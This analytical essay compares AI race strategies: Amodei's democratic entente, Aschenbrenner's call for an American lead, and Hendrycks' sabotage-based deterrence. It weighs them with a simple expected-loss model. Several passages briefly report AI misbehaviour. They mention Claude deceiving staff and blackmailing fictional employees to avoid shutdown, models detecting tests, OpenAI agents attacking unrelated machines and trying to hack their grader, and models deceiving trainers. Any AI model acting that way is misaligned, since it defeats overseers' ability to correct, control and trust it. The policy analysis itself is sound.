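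Amodei's beliefs put him near the bottom of the table. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he worries that the leader in AI may keep widening its lead over everyone else. He doubts that nuclear weapons would protect the countries left behind, because powerful AI might find their submarines, manipulate the people who run their arsenals, or attack the satellites that detect launches. Even a stable balance might resemble *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where several blocs repress their own people and none can conquer the others. He would presumably give such a balance a loss well above zero.

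With beliefs like these, Amodei could dislike domination by his own coalition almost as much as domination by China's government and still recommend the entente. The evidence that his F is low is that he treats foreign intervention as a benefit. His F might even be negative, if he thinks the coalition's dominance would free more than a billion people from a regime that AI would otherwise make permanent. Someone who expects a balance of power to hold, and to be tolerable, needs a much lower F than Amodei to recommend the entente.

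In the January essay, Amodei also says people should worry "substantially more" about powerful actors using AI to seize power than about individuals or small groups using it for mass destruction, though he expects that such groups could kill millions. Worry depends on a danger's likelihood as well as its severity, so this comparison doesn't reveal A directly, but it does suggest that his fear of autocracy is sincere.

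### A race that nobody wins

The strategy's best-known critic is Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he calls it "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. He argues that a race to build something nobody can control has no winner. Tegmark has also written that people who worry about AI safety are split, and that one camp wants to "race to superintelligence safely" because it thinks someone will build it anyway and it had better be their own side.

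If superintelligence can't be controlled, a win by either the coalition or its rival ends in loss of control. F and A then drop out of the calculation, and preferences about who should win make no difference, as Tegmark claims. Those preferences matter once control is a real possibility. Suppose whoever builds superintelligence has an even chance of controlling it, and a rival is certain to build it if the coalition holds back. The expected loss is 0.5 + 0.5F if the coalition builds first and 0.5 + 0.5A if it doesn't, so anyone who would rather see the coalition win will want it to build. If the rival would stop as well, holding back carries almost no loss and is clearly better. Tegmark and Amodei may well have similar values but disagree about whether control is possible and whether China would stop.

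On loss of control, Amodei calls misalignment "a real risk with a measurable probability", but he denies that it is inevitable or that anyone can show from first principles that it is even probable. The usual argument for doom is that AI systems will learn that power helps with any goal and so come to seek it. He thinks this is too tidy to count as a proof. But he describes laboratory tests in which Claude deceived Anthropic's staff, or blackmailed fictional employees who were about to shut it down, and he admits that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. He also doesn't expect AI systems to keep one another in check, since companies train them in similar ways and they might all fail together. On balance he believes the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully.

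The ceiling on F depends on how much the entente changes the overall risk, so even a precise figure for that risk would not determine F. The entente might raise the risk by speeding up development, or lower it by giving the leader time to be careful. In the middle row of the table, with A at 0.5, F can be at most 0.25. If the entente also raised the chance of losing control by five percentage points, and lowered the chance of a peaceful balance by the same amount, the ceiling would fall to 0.17. With a shift of fifteen points, the ceiling would be zero, and nobody who saw any harm in the coalition's dominance could support the strategy.

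Amodei (2026) returned to the question at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their systems and on how governments regulate them, and he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds. With the right choices, he says, the risk can be "very small". He also says that the "race to the top" he has long advocated, in which companies compete on safety, doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. This comes close to rejecting the view Tegmark ascribes to the racing camp.

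Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts his optimism more than he argues for it. The risk could depend on people's choices and still be very large, if the right choices are expensive or would take decades to work out.

### Good states and bad states

Other critics object to the way the strategy divides up the world. A writer in Current Affairs, responding to the January essay, accuses Amodei of a "shockingly simplistic" view of international relations in which good democracies must stop bad autocracies. The writer points out that the world's most lethal military was then under an American president who had "just invaded one sovereign country". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accusing Amodei of wanting to uphold "Washington's monopolistic hegemony".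 The Global Times speaks for a government that wants hegemony itself, but its motives don't affect whether the complaint is correct.

Amodei answers part of this in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He says he doesn't single out China from animus, and argues that no other country combines such strong AI with autocratic rule and such advanced surveillance. He thinks the Chinese people, who have no voice in what their government does, are the most likely to suffer from its AI. Among the actors that might misuse AI to seize power, he ranks the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies with advanced AI second, ahead of both other undemocratic countries with large data centres and AI companies, including his own. He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which people need to fight disease but which sometimes attacks the body. Because AI tools need so few operators, a government could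 use them to get around the usual safeguards, which he thinks some democracies are already losing.

This concession affects F more than he acknowledges. Suppose dominance by a coalition that stays democratic has a loss of 0.05, and dominance by an autocracy has a loss of 0.5. If the coalition's leading member has a one-in-five chance of becoming an autocracy while it still holds the lead, the expected loss from the coalition's dominance is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14, nearly three times the loss if the coalition were certain to stay democratic. At even odds, it is about 0.28. An "eternal 1991" would give a democracy plenty of time to fail, so the longer the advantage lasts, the less reassuring it is that democracies held it at the start.

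### Limits at home

The January essay goes much further than the 2024 one in proposing limits on what democracies may do. Amodei says they should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them "more like our autocratic adversaries". He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely. He notes that American law might allow the government to record every conversation held in public. This used to be pointless because nobody could listen to them all, but AI could now transcribe the recordings and map people's loyalties. He would support new civil liberties legislation, or possibly a constitutional amendment, to close such gaps.

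Autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy are harder cases, because democracies have legitimate uses for both. He mainly fears that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation, and he suggests that branches of government other than the executive might need to oversee these systems directly. If such rules worked, they would bind the winner. They would also make a democracy less likely to become an autocracy while it held the lead, which would give foreigners some protection too.

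Otherwise, the limits protect people outside the coalition much less. The ban on surveillance is explicitly domestic. Amodei still wants the United States and its allies to achieve "predominance" in powerful AI so that they can contain autocracies and limit their abuses. He also wants democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside".

Amodei's call for an international taboo on the worst uses of AI might protect outsiders directly. He would argue that mass surveillance, mass propaganda and certain offensive uses of autonomous weapons should in some cases be crimes against humanity. If the taboo applied to democracies as well, it would rule out some of what a dominant coalition could do abroad. But a coalition with a decisive lead would have little to fear from anyone who tried to enforce it. Amodei also floats a stronger position, that autocracy may become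 unacceptable once powerful AI exists. Anyone who holds that view would count ending foreign autocracies as a benefit of winning, which lowers F further.

By January 2026, Amodei was giving much more attention to how democratic governments might dominate their own citizens, but not to how the coalition might dominate other countries. He was still generally sceptical about international cooperation on AI, with a possible exception for biological weapons, since even dictators don't want terrorists to have them. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz agreed with him about export controls but thought his aggressively adversarial framing was unlikely to lead to good outcomes. He read Amodei's essay as essentially a commitment to racing.

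### Slowing down without losing the lead

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello, and called for government to have the power to intervene in the deployment of dangerous systems. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* notes that his September proposal went further, aiming to manage the pace of the whole industry.

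Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the system that graded them. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is far less than the catastrophe that counts as 1 on the scale used here, but he expects the possible damage to keep growing if AI gets more powerful without better safeguards.

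He also changed his mind about the value of extra time. When others proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now he believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong".

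Amodei's plan has three parts. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express describes four levels of coordination with China, rising from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Amodei was far more sceptical of such coordination in January. His reason for seeking it now, reported in KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), is that pacing the whole world's progress "will require cooperation with China".

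He came to think that loss of control was more likely on the current path than he had thought, that time would reduce the risk more, and that some agreement with Beijing was worth attempting. These changes in belief don't require a change in how bad he thinks domination is, and he gives no sign of one.

Amodei's view of a Chinese victory stayed the same. The September essay calls a Chinese lead a "grave danger" for the world, and NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* quotes its advice that democracies keep a lead "as large as possible". According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Amodei asked Washington, among other things, not to sell China powerful chips or chip-making equipment and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres. Days later he told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position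 on China". Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, took this as further evidence that he was agitating for an AI Cold War.

The columnist in The New Indian Express sees an unresolved tension in asking the United States both to slow down and to widen its lead. The two goals are compatible for someone who dreads a Chinese victory, because a country with a longer lead can slow down more without being overtaken. They are less compatible if the aim is an agreement. The columnist applies a model of a two-player race in which the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. In that model, the laggard stops sprinting when its fear of a catastrophe grows, not when it runs short of chips. Beijing's first response was hostile. KPBS quotes foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious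 competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. Later that month, though, the White House took steps towards an incident hotline with China, so export controls didn't prevent every kind of cooperation.

In *Part 2*, Amodei still supported both coordinating with China on safety and "holding the line on export controls". He described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In that case, an authoritarian state that built AI would also lose control of it and would dominate no one, so his statement doesn't show that he ranks loss of control above a rival's victory. The choice would be harder if AI could be made safe, but doing so took much longer than the democracies' lead would last.

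Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (1 December 2026) that getting the risk from AI very low would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious.

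Suppose such a pause would lower the chance of losing control by ten percentage points but move thirty points of probability from dominance by the democratic coalition to dominance by China. Someone who still opposed the pause would have to think A was higher than F by at least a third of a catastrophe. If the pause lowered the chance of losing control by only two points more than careful pacing would, a gap of 0.07 would be enough. Amodei seems to think careful pacing could remove most of the risk, so he can oppose a pause without an extreme fear of China. Lifland also cares who wins. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development, as slowly as it could without losing.

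## Calls for a decisive American lead

Lifland would have the United States race only if talks with China failed, whereas Leopold Aschenbrenner assumed from the start that they would. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to align AI systems much smarter than the people supervising them, until the company dismissed him in the spring of 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay arguing that superintelligence is a matter of national security and "the United States must win". He also runs an investment fund. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a blogger's review of his forecasts, notes that many of the fund's bets would profit from the policies he recommends.

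### The Gulf War gap

In 1991 Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had a similar number of troops, yet it destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. According to Situational Awareness, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the difference to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, including guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and tank scopes that worked at night.

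He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, each year brings at least ten years' worth of new weapons, so a lead of two or three years would open a gap as wide as the one in Iraq.

China, unlike Iraq, has nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner thinks a leader could disarm a nuclear rival anyway. He suggests the leader could locate the rival's submarines, sabotage its forces with mouse-sized drones, and build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. Rendall and colleagues report some doubts. The political scientist James Fearon argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome a rival's countermeasures, and others think spies would soon wipe out any lead. New weapons also take time to procure and produce, however brilliant the design. If the sceptics are right, an American lead would give the United States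 less dominance over other countries, but also less protection from them.

### Breaking out of a treaty

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful", because a government could break out of one too easily. He contrasts AI with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so a side that secretly built a few more would have gained very little. If they had cut their arsenals to almost nothing, a few hidden bombs might have been decisive. He thinks an AI treaty would be as fragile as one requiring cuts that deep, since a country that secretly ran ahead for a few months might never be caught.

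The same objection applies to the settlement he prefers, in which other countries give up building superintelligence, because they could cheat too. His settlement would be more stable than a treaty between equals only because the United States would already have superintelligence and could stop anyone else who tried to build it. He compares it to the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which he describes as "ultimately underwritten by American military power". Without American domination, the problem of breakout would return.

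### Time for safety

A lead would also give the United States time to make sure it can control what it is building. Aschenbrenner thinks it might need to stop for six months to do this in the middle of an intelligence explosion, when AI systems are rapidly designing better successors. With a two-year lead, it could stop and still be eighteen months ahead. If its lead were only two months, stopping would put it four months behind, so he expects it would press on without stopping. Even if it won, he thinks the victory would probably be pyrrhic, because the struggle would have brought the world close to destroying itself.

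But each month spent on safety shortens the military lead by a month. In *IV. The Project*, a later chapter of the essay, Aschenbrenner imagines officials who see ambiguous safety results and consider delaying the next training run by three months. Then they learn that China has stolen the American system and is racing ahead with it. Their decision would show how bad they thought a Chinese victory would be compared with losing control of AI. He ends the example by asking "what should we do?" and doesn't answer.

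He is clearer about which dangers the lead should reduce. He says that if America and its allies lose, "we risk it all", which suggests a high A. He takes loss of control seriously, though he thinks researchers will probably solve the technical problem given enough time. He also fears that new means of mass killing will spread to states such as North Korea, and says that, viewed historically, these weapons are the greatest existential risk from AI. He doesn't list American power over other countries as a cost.

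Choosing a healthy lead reveals little about F, because the lead is supposed to reduce three dangers at once. In an invented example, a tight race has a 0.25 chance of ending in loss of control, 0.20 in a great-power war or an equally destructive attack with weapons that AI helped invent, 0.25 in Chinese dominance, 0.20 in American dominance and 0.10 in a peaceful balance. A healthy lead changes these chances to 0.10 for loss of control, 0.10 for war or such an attack, 0.05 for Chinese dominance, 0.70 for American dominance and 0.05 for a peaceful balance. With ω at 1 and A at 0.5, the benefit is 0.15 from the lower chance of loss of control, 0.10 from war and 0.10 from Chinese dominance, or 0.35 in total. Dividing by the 0.50 rise in American dominance gives a ceiling on F of 0.70.

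Someone with these beliefs could think American dominance would be worse than Chinese dominance and still recommend a decisive American lead. If stopping China were the only benefit, the ceiling would be 0.20.

### An offer of non-interference

The best evidence that Aschenbrenner's F is above zero is a passage about values. He writes that he believes in freedom and democracy because he doesn't know "what the right values are", and he trusts experimentation, competition and error correction. He expects superintelligence to let its owners lock in their own plan for humanity, and thinks anyone would find that hard to resist. This argument applies to Americans as much as to anyone else, because if nobody knows the right values, nobody should be able to impose theirs on the world, even with good intentions.

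Aschenbrenner hopes Americans will follow "the wisdom of the Framers" and let radically different values flourish. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China and other rivals a guarantee of non-interference and a share of superintelligence's peaceful benefits. It would also promise not to use superintelligence offensively against countries that accepted its terms. Those countries would give up their own superintelligence projects, commit to using AI safely, and accept restrictions on technologies with military uses.

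The offer protects some of the pluralism he cares about, because countries could keep living by their own values. It is gentler towards foreign governments than Amodei's plan, which aims to weaken autocracies from the inside. But the people under those governments might not benefit. Chinese citizens would still have no control over their government, which would itself depend on American restraint.

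The countries that accepted would be in much the same position as Pettit's slave with the kind master. They couldn't enforce the American promise, and they would have given up the one technology that might have let them. Aschenbrenner recognizes this problem when China is the dominant power. He allows that the Chinese Communist Party might behave responsibly with superintelligence, "leaving each to their own", but he refuses to rely on that. Yet his deal asks China to rely on the United States in the same way. Democracies may have a better record than dictators, but China would still have no control over what the United States does.

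The promise of non-interference might also be hard to keep. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. To prevent that, the United States would have to watch foreign laboratories and data centres more and more closely and sometimes shut them down, so the promise would need a very large exception.

Close allies might get something firmer. Aschenbrenner suggests an inner alliance with Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO members, perhaps modelled on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill promised not to use nuclear weapons against anyone else without each other's consent. A veto like this would limit the winner, and it would protect outsiders whenever an ally objected to an attack. But it would last only as long as the United States honoured it. Britain gave up its right of consent in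 1948.

### War as part of the scenery

Aschenbrenner acknowledges the danger of war. He says the incentives for first strikes will be "tremendous", at least initially, and sees "a real chance" that the last stage of the race will happen during a world war. Some analysts expected China to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, about when he thought AGI might arrive.

He presents all this as the situation in which the United States will have to act, and doesn't count it as a drawback of his strategy. But his own explanation of the danger suggests that he should. He says rivals will have a limited time to disable the leader's data centres before it develops defences that leave those rivals "permanently in the dust". They have this reason to attack only if someone is about to pull ahead for good, which is what he wants the United States to do.

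He could answer that one country will take a clear lead whatever the United States does, and that two closely matched countries would both be tempted to strike. A long lead might even make war less likely by convincing the country behind that it had no hope. The table shows how much this matters, using the same tight race as before. In every row, the lead has a 0.10 chance of loss of control, a 0.05 chance of Chinese dominance and a 0.05 chance of a peaceful balance.

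| Chance of war with the lead | Chance of American dominance | F is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.45 | 0.35 | 0 |

Assuming the lead does not change the danger of war means using the row for 0.20. If the lead made war ten percentage points more likely, the ceiling would fall only to 0.50. The recommendation can hold even if the danger is considerably greater, because the alternative is so bad.

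The result would be very different if both countries could agree to hold back. Suppose such an agreement carried a 0.10 chance of loss of control, a 0.05 chance of war, a 0.10 chance of dominance by each side, and a 0.65 chance of a peaceful balance. Compared with this agreement, the lead in the row for 0.20 makes sense only if F is −0.25 or less, so only someone who actively wanted American dominance would choose it. Doubling A to 1 would raise that limit only to −0.20. Aschenbrenner's case therefore depends heavily on his claim that no treaty could work, which he covers in a paragraph and a footnote.

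It's unclear whether China would attack. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. They also doubt that an attack would destroy a rival's AI programme. But they think a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the state could see that an intelligence explosion was under way.

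Aschenbrenner's deal requires China to see roughly that. He wants to make the offer once American victory is clear, partly to head off "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage. Until then, China has little reason to accept. As that point approaches, it has more reason to strike, and waiting would get it, at best, a promise it couldn't enforce. China could more easily trust an offer made earlier, while it could still retaliate, but that offer would look much more like the treaty he rejects.

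### Rulers at home

In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will take charge of American AI development by 2027 or 2028, perhaps through contracts with a merged group of companies. He thinks leaving it in private hands would be worse, because a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government without the help of employees, most of whom AI would have replaced. He argues that courts, legislatures and generals who refuse illegal orders constrain elected governments, and that these checks have lasted for hundreds of years. He adds that the armed forces could already kill nearly every civilian in the country, and Americans don't guard against that by giving private companies nuclear weapons.

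The comparison with nuclear weapons has a weakness. Unlike a nuclear bomb, the surveillance systems and robotic police that Aschenbrenner fears in a dictator's hands could also let a president read people's messages or break up a demonstration. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), on how a national project should work, warns that traditional checks and balances "weren't designed for this" and calls for robust oversight.

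Aschenbrenner wants Congress involved and suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's leading officials. He notes that Congress and even the vice president didn't know about the Manhattan Project, and thinks this time should be different. But he admits that almost nobody has worked out how the checks would operate, and he thinks the government must take charge "regardless of the Administration". His proposal therefore doesn't answer Rendall and colleagues' worry about dictators at home. They also cite a New York Times report from September 2026 that President Trump thinks a smart president is all that is needed to rein in AI.

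Aschenbrenner calls his argument Burkean, after Edmund Burke, the statesman who distrusted sudden changes to old institutions. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* replies that someone with Burke's instincts would prefer stronger governance inside the companies, slower state involvement and several private projects running in parallel. Aschenbrenner thinks the situation will change every week during an intelligence explosion, too fast for ordinary regulation. A single chain of command could act faster, but fewer people could refuse an order. Anyone setting a value for F should count this risk to Americans as well as the loss to foreigners.

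### Two official versions

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essay appeared, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed something similar. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* is a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would fund long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon would give the project priority for supplies. All twelve commissioners voted to approve the report.

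The recommendation contains no safety conditions. It doesn't mention using a lead to allow time for caution, the chance that China might attack, or any offer to other countries. The report's introduction warns that Xi Jinping's growing personal power has increased the risk of conflict, but it treats this as a danger coming from China. It also criticises China for trying to make every other country more dependent on its goods, and for seeking a "multipolarization" that would constrain the United States and its allies. The commissioners evidently saw a multipolar world as a substantial loss. Their objection to dependence on China doesn't show whether they would object to other countries depending on the United States.

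In an interview with Axios (2025), two of them answered questions about safety. Asked whether humans might lose control of AGI, Michael Kuiken said he would "take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week". He ranked F below A, but the question was about k. He also acknowledged risks along the way, which "we're gonna have to confront". Randall Schriver, the Commission's vice chair, said he would worry more about being asleep while China surged ahead than about a lack of regulation.

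The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025), from the London think tank Chatham House, describes three aims: cutting regulation, building data centres and chip factories, and exporting American AI while countering China. The plan mentions working with allies on export controls, but according to Chatham House it doesn't call for global collaboration on AI safety or security. The plan presents China mainly as a competitor for markets and for influence in international organisations, so it contains little about the danger of war.

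It says more about other countries' independence. The government would help American companies sell "full-stack AI export packages" of hardware, models, software, applications and standards. Chatham House thinks the aim is to tie partners into a system they would find hard to leave, much as offices around the world came to depend on Microsoft. Aschenbrenner would have the United States offer countries that gave up superintelligence a share of the benefits and a promise not to attack them. Here, the United States would seek other countries as customers, without making that promise.

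A supplier that could cut off a country's AI would have considerable power over it, even if it never did. Countries can limit that power by buying from China instead, at least until one side wins outright. They can also use the open models that the plan encourages American companies to release, which people can download, modify and run on their own machines. A government that had downloaded one wouldn't need American permission to keep using it, though it would still need chips, and newer models might not be open. Chatham House reports that the European Union, India, Canada and Brazil have begun trying to reduce their dependence on foreign technology, but their efforts have been small so far.

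### Predicting a race and starting one

Aschenbrenner says his main claim about the government project is "not normative, but descriptive". He expects the project to happen whether or not anyone likes it. But some of his readers could make it happen, and believing his prediction may change what they do.

Scholars of international relations call it securitisation when someone with authority declares that something threatens the nation's survival, the audience agrees, and measures that would once have seemed outrageous become acceptable. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, warns that leaders who believe AI will settle the nation's fate within a few years could justify almost anything to win. He cites the red scares of the Cold War, and the fear that one country after another would turn communist, which led the United States to support coups in Latin America and fight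 in Vietnam. His argument that the stakes were false relied partly on technical doubts that have not held up well. He claimed that language models couldn't reason, a few months before OpenAI released o1, a model that works through problems step by step, but his warning about how frightened governments behave doesn't depend on those doubts.

Rendall and colleagues question whether there is a race. China doesn't talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and neither country has the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that American-associated actors have constructed and promoted almost all of the race narrative. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which may gain from it. If the narrative becomes widely accepted, China may feel compelled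 to compete.

In 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen "if and when" China's leaders recognized the importance of AGI, and he expected the technology itself to convince them. Kuiken gave a similar reason for urgency, saying that the United States should assume China's progress could surprise it at any time. *America's Superintelligence Project* says the race has already begun, citing about $250 billion in Chinese infrastructure spending, adjusted for prices.

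Public behaviour can't show whether China is racing, because a secret programme and no programme look much the same from outside. The United States might lose its lead if it wrongly assumes that China isn't racing, but it might start a race if it wrongly assumes that China is. An openly declared American crash programme would probably do more than any essay to persuade Beijing to race. Rivals can also reassure each other. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

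### The forecasts by late 2026

Aschenbrenner gave dates for his predictions, so readers can check some of them. His technical forecasts have done well. He thought models would improve greatly if they could spend much longer thinking about a problem, and companies soon began selling models that worked this way. The best score he cited on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, was 60%, and he expected AI to master the test within another generation or two of models. By May 2026, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had scored 94.3%. He was also right that electricity would become a major constraint on building data centres.

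Aschenbrenner's hopes for alignment look weaker. He thought AI systems often learn to do what their developers mean, but later experiments found that some models deceived their trainers, and that some that cheated on tasks went on to misbehave more widely. He also predicted "genuinely terrifying demonstrations", such as AI autonomously hacking critical systems. The 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents came fairly close, though he expected such events to push governments into action.

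The politics has mostly gone differently. By May 2026, American AI companies hadn't merged into a national effort, Congress hadn't provided trillions of dollars, and no coalition of democracies had formed to build AGI. The government used the language of the Manhattan Project for its Genesis Mission, announced in November 2025, but the mission only organised national laboratories to use AI in science. The administration allowed chip sales to Gulf companies on commercial terms, and in December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its powerful H200 chips in return for a 25% payment. *Receipts* also argues that Chinese companies caught up by reading papers and reverse engineering, while Aschenbrenner had worried most about theft.

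By late 2026, his most important dates were still ahead. He thought AGI could arrive by 2027, and expected the government project to be running by 2028 and superintelligence to exist by 2030. His political forecasts could still come true, but they already matter because the lead he recommended depends on them. He wanted the democracies to be about two years ahead, with laboratories secure enough to keep out Chinese spies, and thought a close race was the most dangerous situation. A government that used his essay to justify going faster, while selling advanced chips to its rival and leaving its laboratories open to theft, would be heading for a close race.

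## Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In Aschenbrenner's plan, the most dangerous moment comes just before the United States pulls ahead for good, when its rivals have the most reason to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, nine months after his essay, builds a strategy around that danger. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI companies. They reject both a Manhattan Project for superintelligence and a moratorium. They want the great powers' most dangerous AI projects to remain vulnerable to sabotage by rivals, so that no power tries to win outright.

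### A threat to rivals either way

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* describes the starting point as a dilemma in which rivals are in danger whether a state keeps control of its superintelligence or loses it. Promises of good behaviour would do little to reassure those rivals. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

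Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and design their successors. A recursion makes both domination and loss of control more likely, because the country that starts first could gain a permanent lead while giving its systems the most freedom just when people are supervising them least. They think loss of control is the default outcome if a recursion runs at full speed. If they are right, even America's allies would have reason to object to an American recursion, because trusting Washington's intentions wouldn't protect them from a system that Washington can't control.

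Their answer is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state that sees a rival bidding for dominance threatens to sabotage the project, and carries out the threat if the rival goes ahead. The sabotage could range from covert interference to open attack. A government that expects to be sabotaged has less reason to spend billions on the bid, and since each side can make the same threat, each can deter the other.

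Hendrycks and Khoja think much of this deterrence is already in place. Frontier AI needs enormous data centres that are hard to hide or protect, and chips from a supply chain that a powerful state could block for months or years. Intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, so they would need little encouragement to target AI projects. A country could fortify its projects, but the time and money required would set it back in the AI race.

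States that had to improvise might attack too early, on bad information, or so violently that they started a war. Most of the measures proposed for MAIM aim to prevent this. Rivals would tell each other which projects they regarded as threats and establish an escalation ladder, a sequence of responses that starts mildly and leaves time to back down. They would build data centres away from cities, so that an attack on one was less likely to grow into a wider conflict, and avoid fortifying AI projects in ways that looked like preparation for a breakout. They would also accept inspections of data centres and checks on where their chips were. Hendrycks and Khoja say the simplest version of MAIM needs no new treaty, though more stable versions would add verification and enforcement. They hope MAIM would hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states could move to an arrangement that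 was easier to verify.

### Keeping AI from everyone else

Deterrence is one of three parts of the strategy. The second is non-proliferation, which is needed because terrorists may not respond to threats as governments do. Governments would track advanced chips, stop smugglers, and guard model weights as closely as classified intelligence. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. Developers would add safeguards against misuse, much as companies that make DNA to order screen for dangerous sequences. The third part, competitiveness, covers ways a state can grow stronger without seeking a monopoly. The state would bring AI into its armed forces, make more chips at home in case of an invasion of Taiwan, write clear laws for AI agents, and soften the economic shock of automation.

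The first two parts conflict, because non-proliferation requires laboratories to lock up their models, while MAIM requires rivals to be able to see and interfere with the laboratories' work. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should want laboratories to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. A laboratory would then have to be secure enough to keep out a criminal gang but not so secure that it alarmed the Chinese government. That may be possible, since states are much better at spying than gangs are, but the gap between them would narrow if AI made everyone better at hacking.

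### What rejecting a monopoly reveals

Someone who shares the authors' beliefs about loss of control could prefer MAIM to an American monopoly without disliking domination by the United States. The table uses invented probabilities for three plans to illustrate this.

| Outcome | Fast bid for monopoly | Safe bid for monopoly | MAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Great-power war | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
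| Dominance by one's own side | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Dominance by a rival | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Peaceful balance | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

With ω at 1, preferring MAIM to the fast bid implies only that F is at least −3. Someone would choose the fast bid only if they thought their own side's dominance was more than three times as good as catastrophe is bad. Preferring MAIM to the safe bid would imply a much higher minimum for F, 0.08, because both carry the same chance of losing control and MAIM carries a higher chance of war. Hendrycks and colleagues never have to make this second choice, because they expect rivals to threaten a well-controlled project too.

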